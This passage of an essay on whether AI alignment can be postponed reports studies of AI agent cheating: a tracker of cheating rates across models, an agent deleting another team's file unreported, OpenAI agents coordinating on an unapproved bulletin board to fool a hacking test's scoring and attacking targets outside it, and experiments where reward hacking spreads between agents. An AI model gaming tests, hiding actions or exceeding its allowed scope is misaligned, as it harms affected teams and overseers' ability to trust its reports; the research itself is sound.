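Nobody can yet test whether good behaviour would survive the change to superintelligence, but experiments can show whether it survives smaller changes. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each version. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team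 was using and didn't report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The error ranges are wide, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the worst model cheated almost eighty times as often as the best, which can't be chance, and some of the most capable models cheated least. These results favour Leike and Garriga-Alonso's position over the view that greater ability by itself leads to more cheating, but they can't show whether a model cheats less or has become better at cheating unnoticed.

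Other tests of OpenAI's models were less reassuring. In July, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scoring of a hacking test. This was the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two months later, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that Astra, when asked only to complete a simulated hacking test, attacked targets outside it more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. The low score in December came from a later version of Astra on a different test. OpenAI may therefore have learned from the failure, as Garriga-Alonso would expect, or the two tests may measure different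 behaviors. AISI has also warned, according to The Decoder, that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied what happens when an agent that behaves well alone joins a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and the design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems, but each problem had one incorrect test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. These are the results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

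| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team whose shared record was still empty, after learning that code which passed the tests would be accepted | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
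| On a new problem in the same conversation, without having seen one | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, without one | 2% |

The habit was weaker than these figures suggest. When new agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on the new problem if the predecessor had seen a cheat, compared with 32% if it had not. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem. Many agents wrote that they took the acceptance as permission, which is a different fault from secretly working against their developers.

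Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so it probably fails to report in that situation less than 4% of the time. But Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So a developer can't assume that a model that resists cheating in one group will resist it in another.

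That matters for Leike's plan because automated researchers will work in groups. The nine copies of Claude in the April experiment shared their findings and code, and cheating spread among Vaid's agents through that kind of sharing. Audits of one copy at a time would miss this. Some remedies worked. An honest agent's warning cut cheating sharply if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, though 82% still cheated if it came afterwards. But somebody has to recognise the cheat first, and although Vaid knew which test was wrong, there may be nobody who knows this in research on superintelligence.

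### What would count as postponement

Leike still describes the old requirement, says it is unmet, and says people must meet it to succeed at building superintelligence. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment similarly leaves the task of aligning the most powerful AIs to the AIs that come before them. But a postponed task still has to be done, and certain results would show that developers were on course to do it.

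The most direct evidence would be a method that kept working without repairs. Developers would write down how they planned to align a much more capable model and predict how it would behave, then train it without adjusting the method to the results. Outsiders would look for faults the developers had not known about. If the predictions held through several generations and long training on real-world tasks, Hubinger's main worry would look much weaker. But developers would still be learning only from failures they could see if every new model needed a new fix.

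Researchers can run a harder version of this test on "model organisms", which are models they deliberately make misaligned. Hubinger, quoted in Transformer, says these provide "a testing ground for iteration". One team could give a model aims that its behaviour doesn't reveal, and another could try to find and remove them without knowing what they were. Hubinger expects the best evidence for a training method to come eventually from such models. He also warns that developers might learn to detect misalignment reliably and still have no good way to fix it.

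Researchers could test automated researchers in much the same way, by planting errors in alignment studies and counting how many the AIs and their human supervisors find. Using models from several companies would show how many errors all of them miss, which is what Leike's critic wanted to know. Garriga-Alonso has said it would be bad news for his view if models that seemed aligned produced false safety research without visible signs. Unlike Dalrymple's private impression that models had become wiser, results of this kind would persuade people who don't share Garriga-Alonso's optimism.

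Developers would also have to say what they will do if they don't get these results. Leike's essay explains how an automated researcher could succeed, but not what Anthropic should do if the researcher fails or nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. Under Anthropic's current policy, its promise to delay a highly capable model lapses if the company loses its lead. A company that began building a superintelligence while Leike's hard problem was still unsolved would have dropped the requirement, even if it had sincerely planned to meet it.
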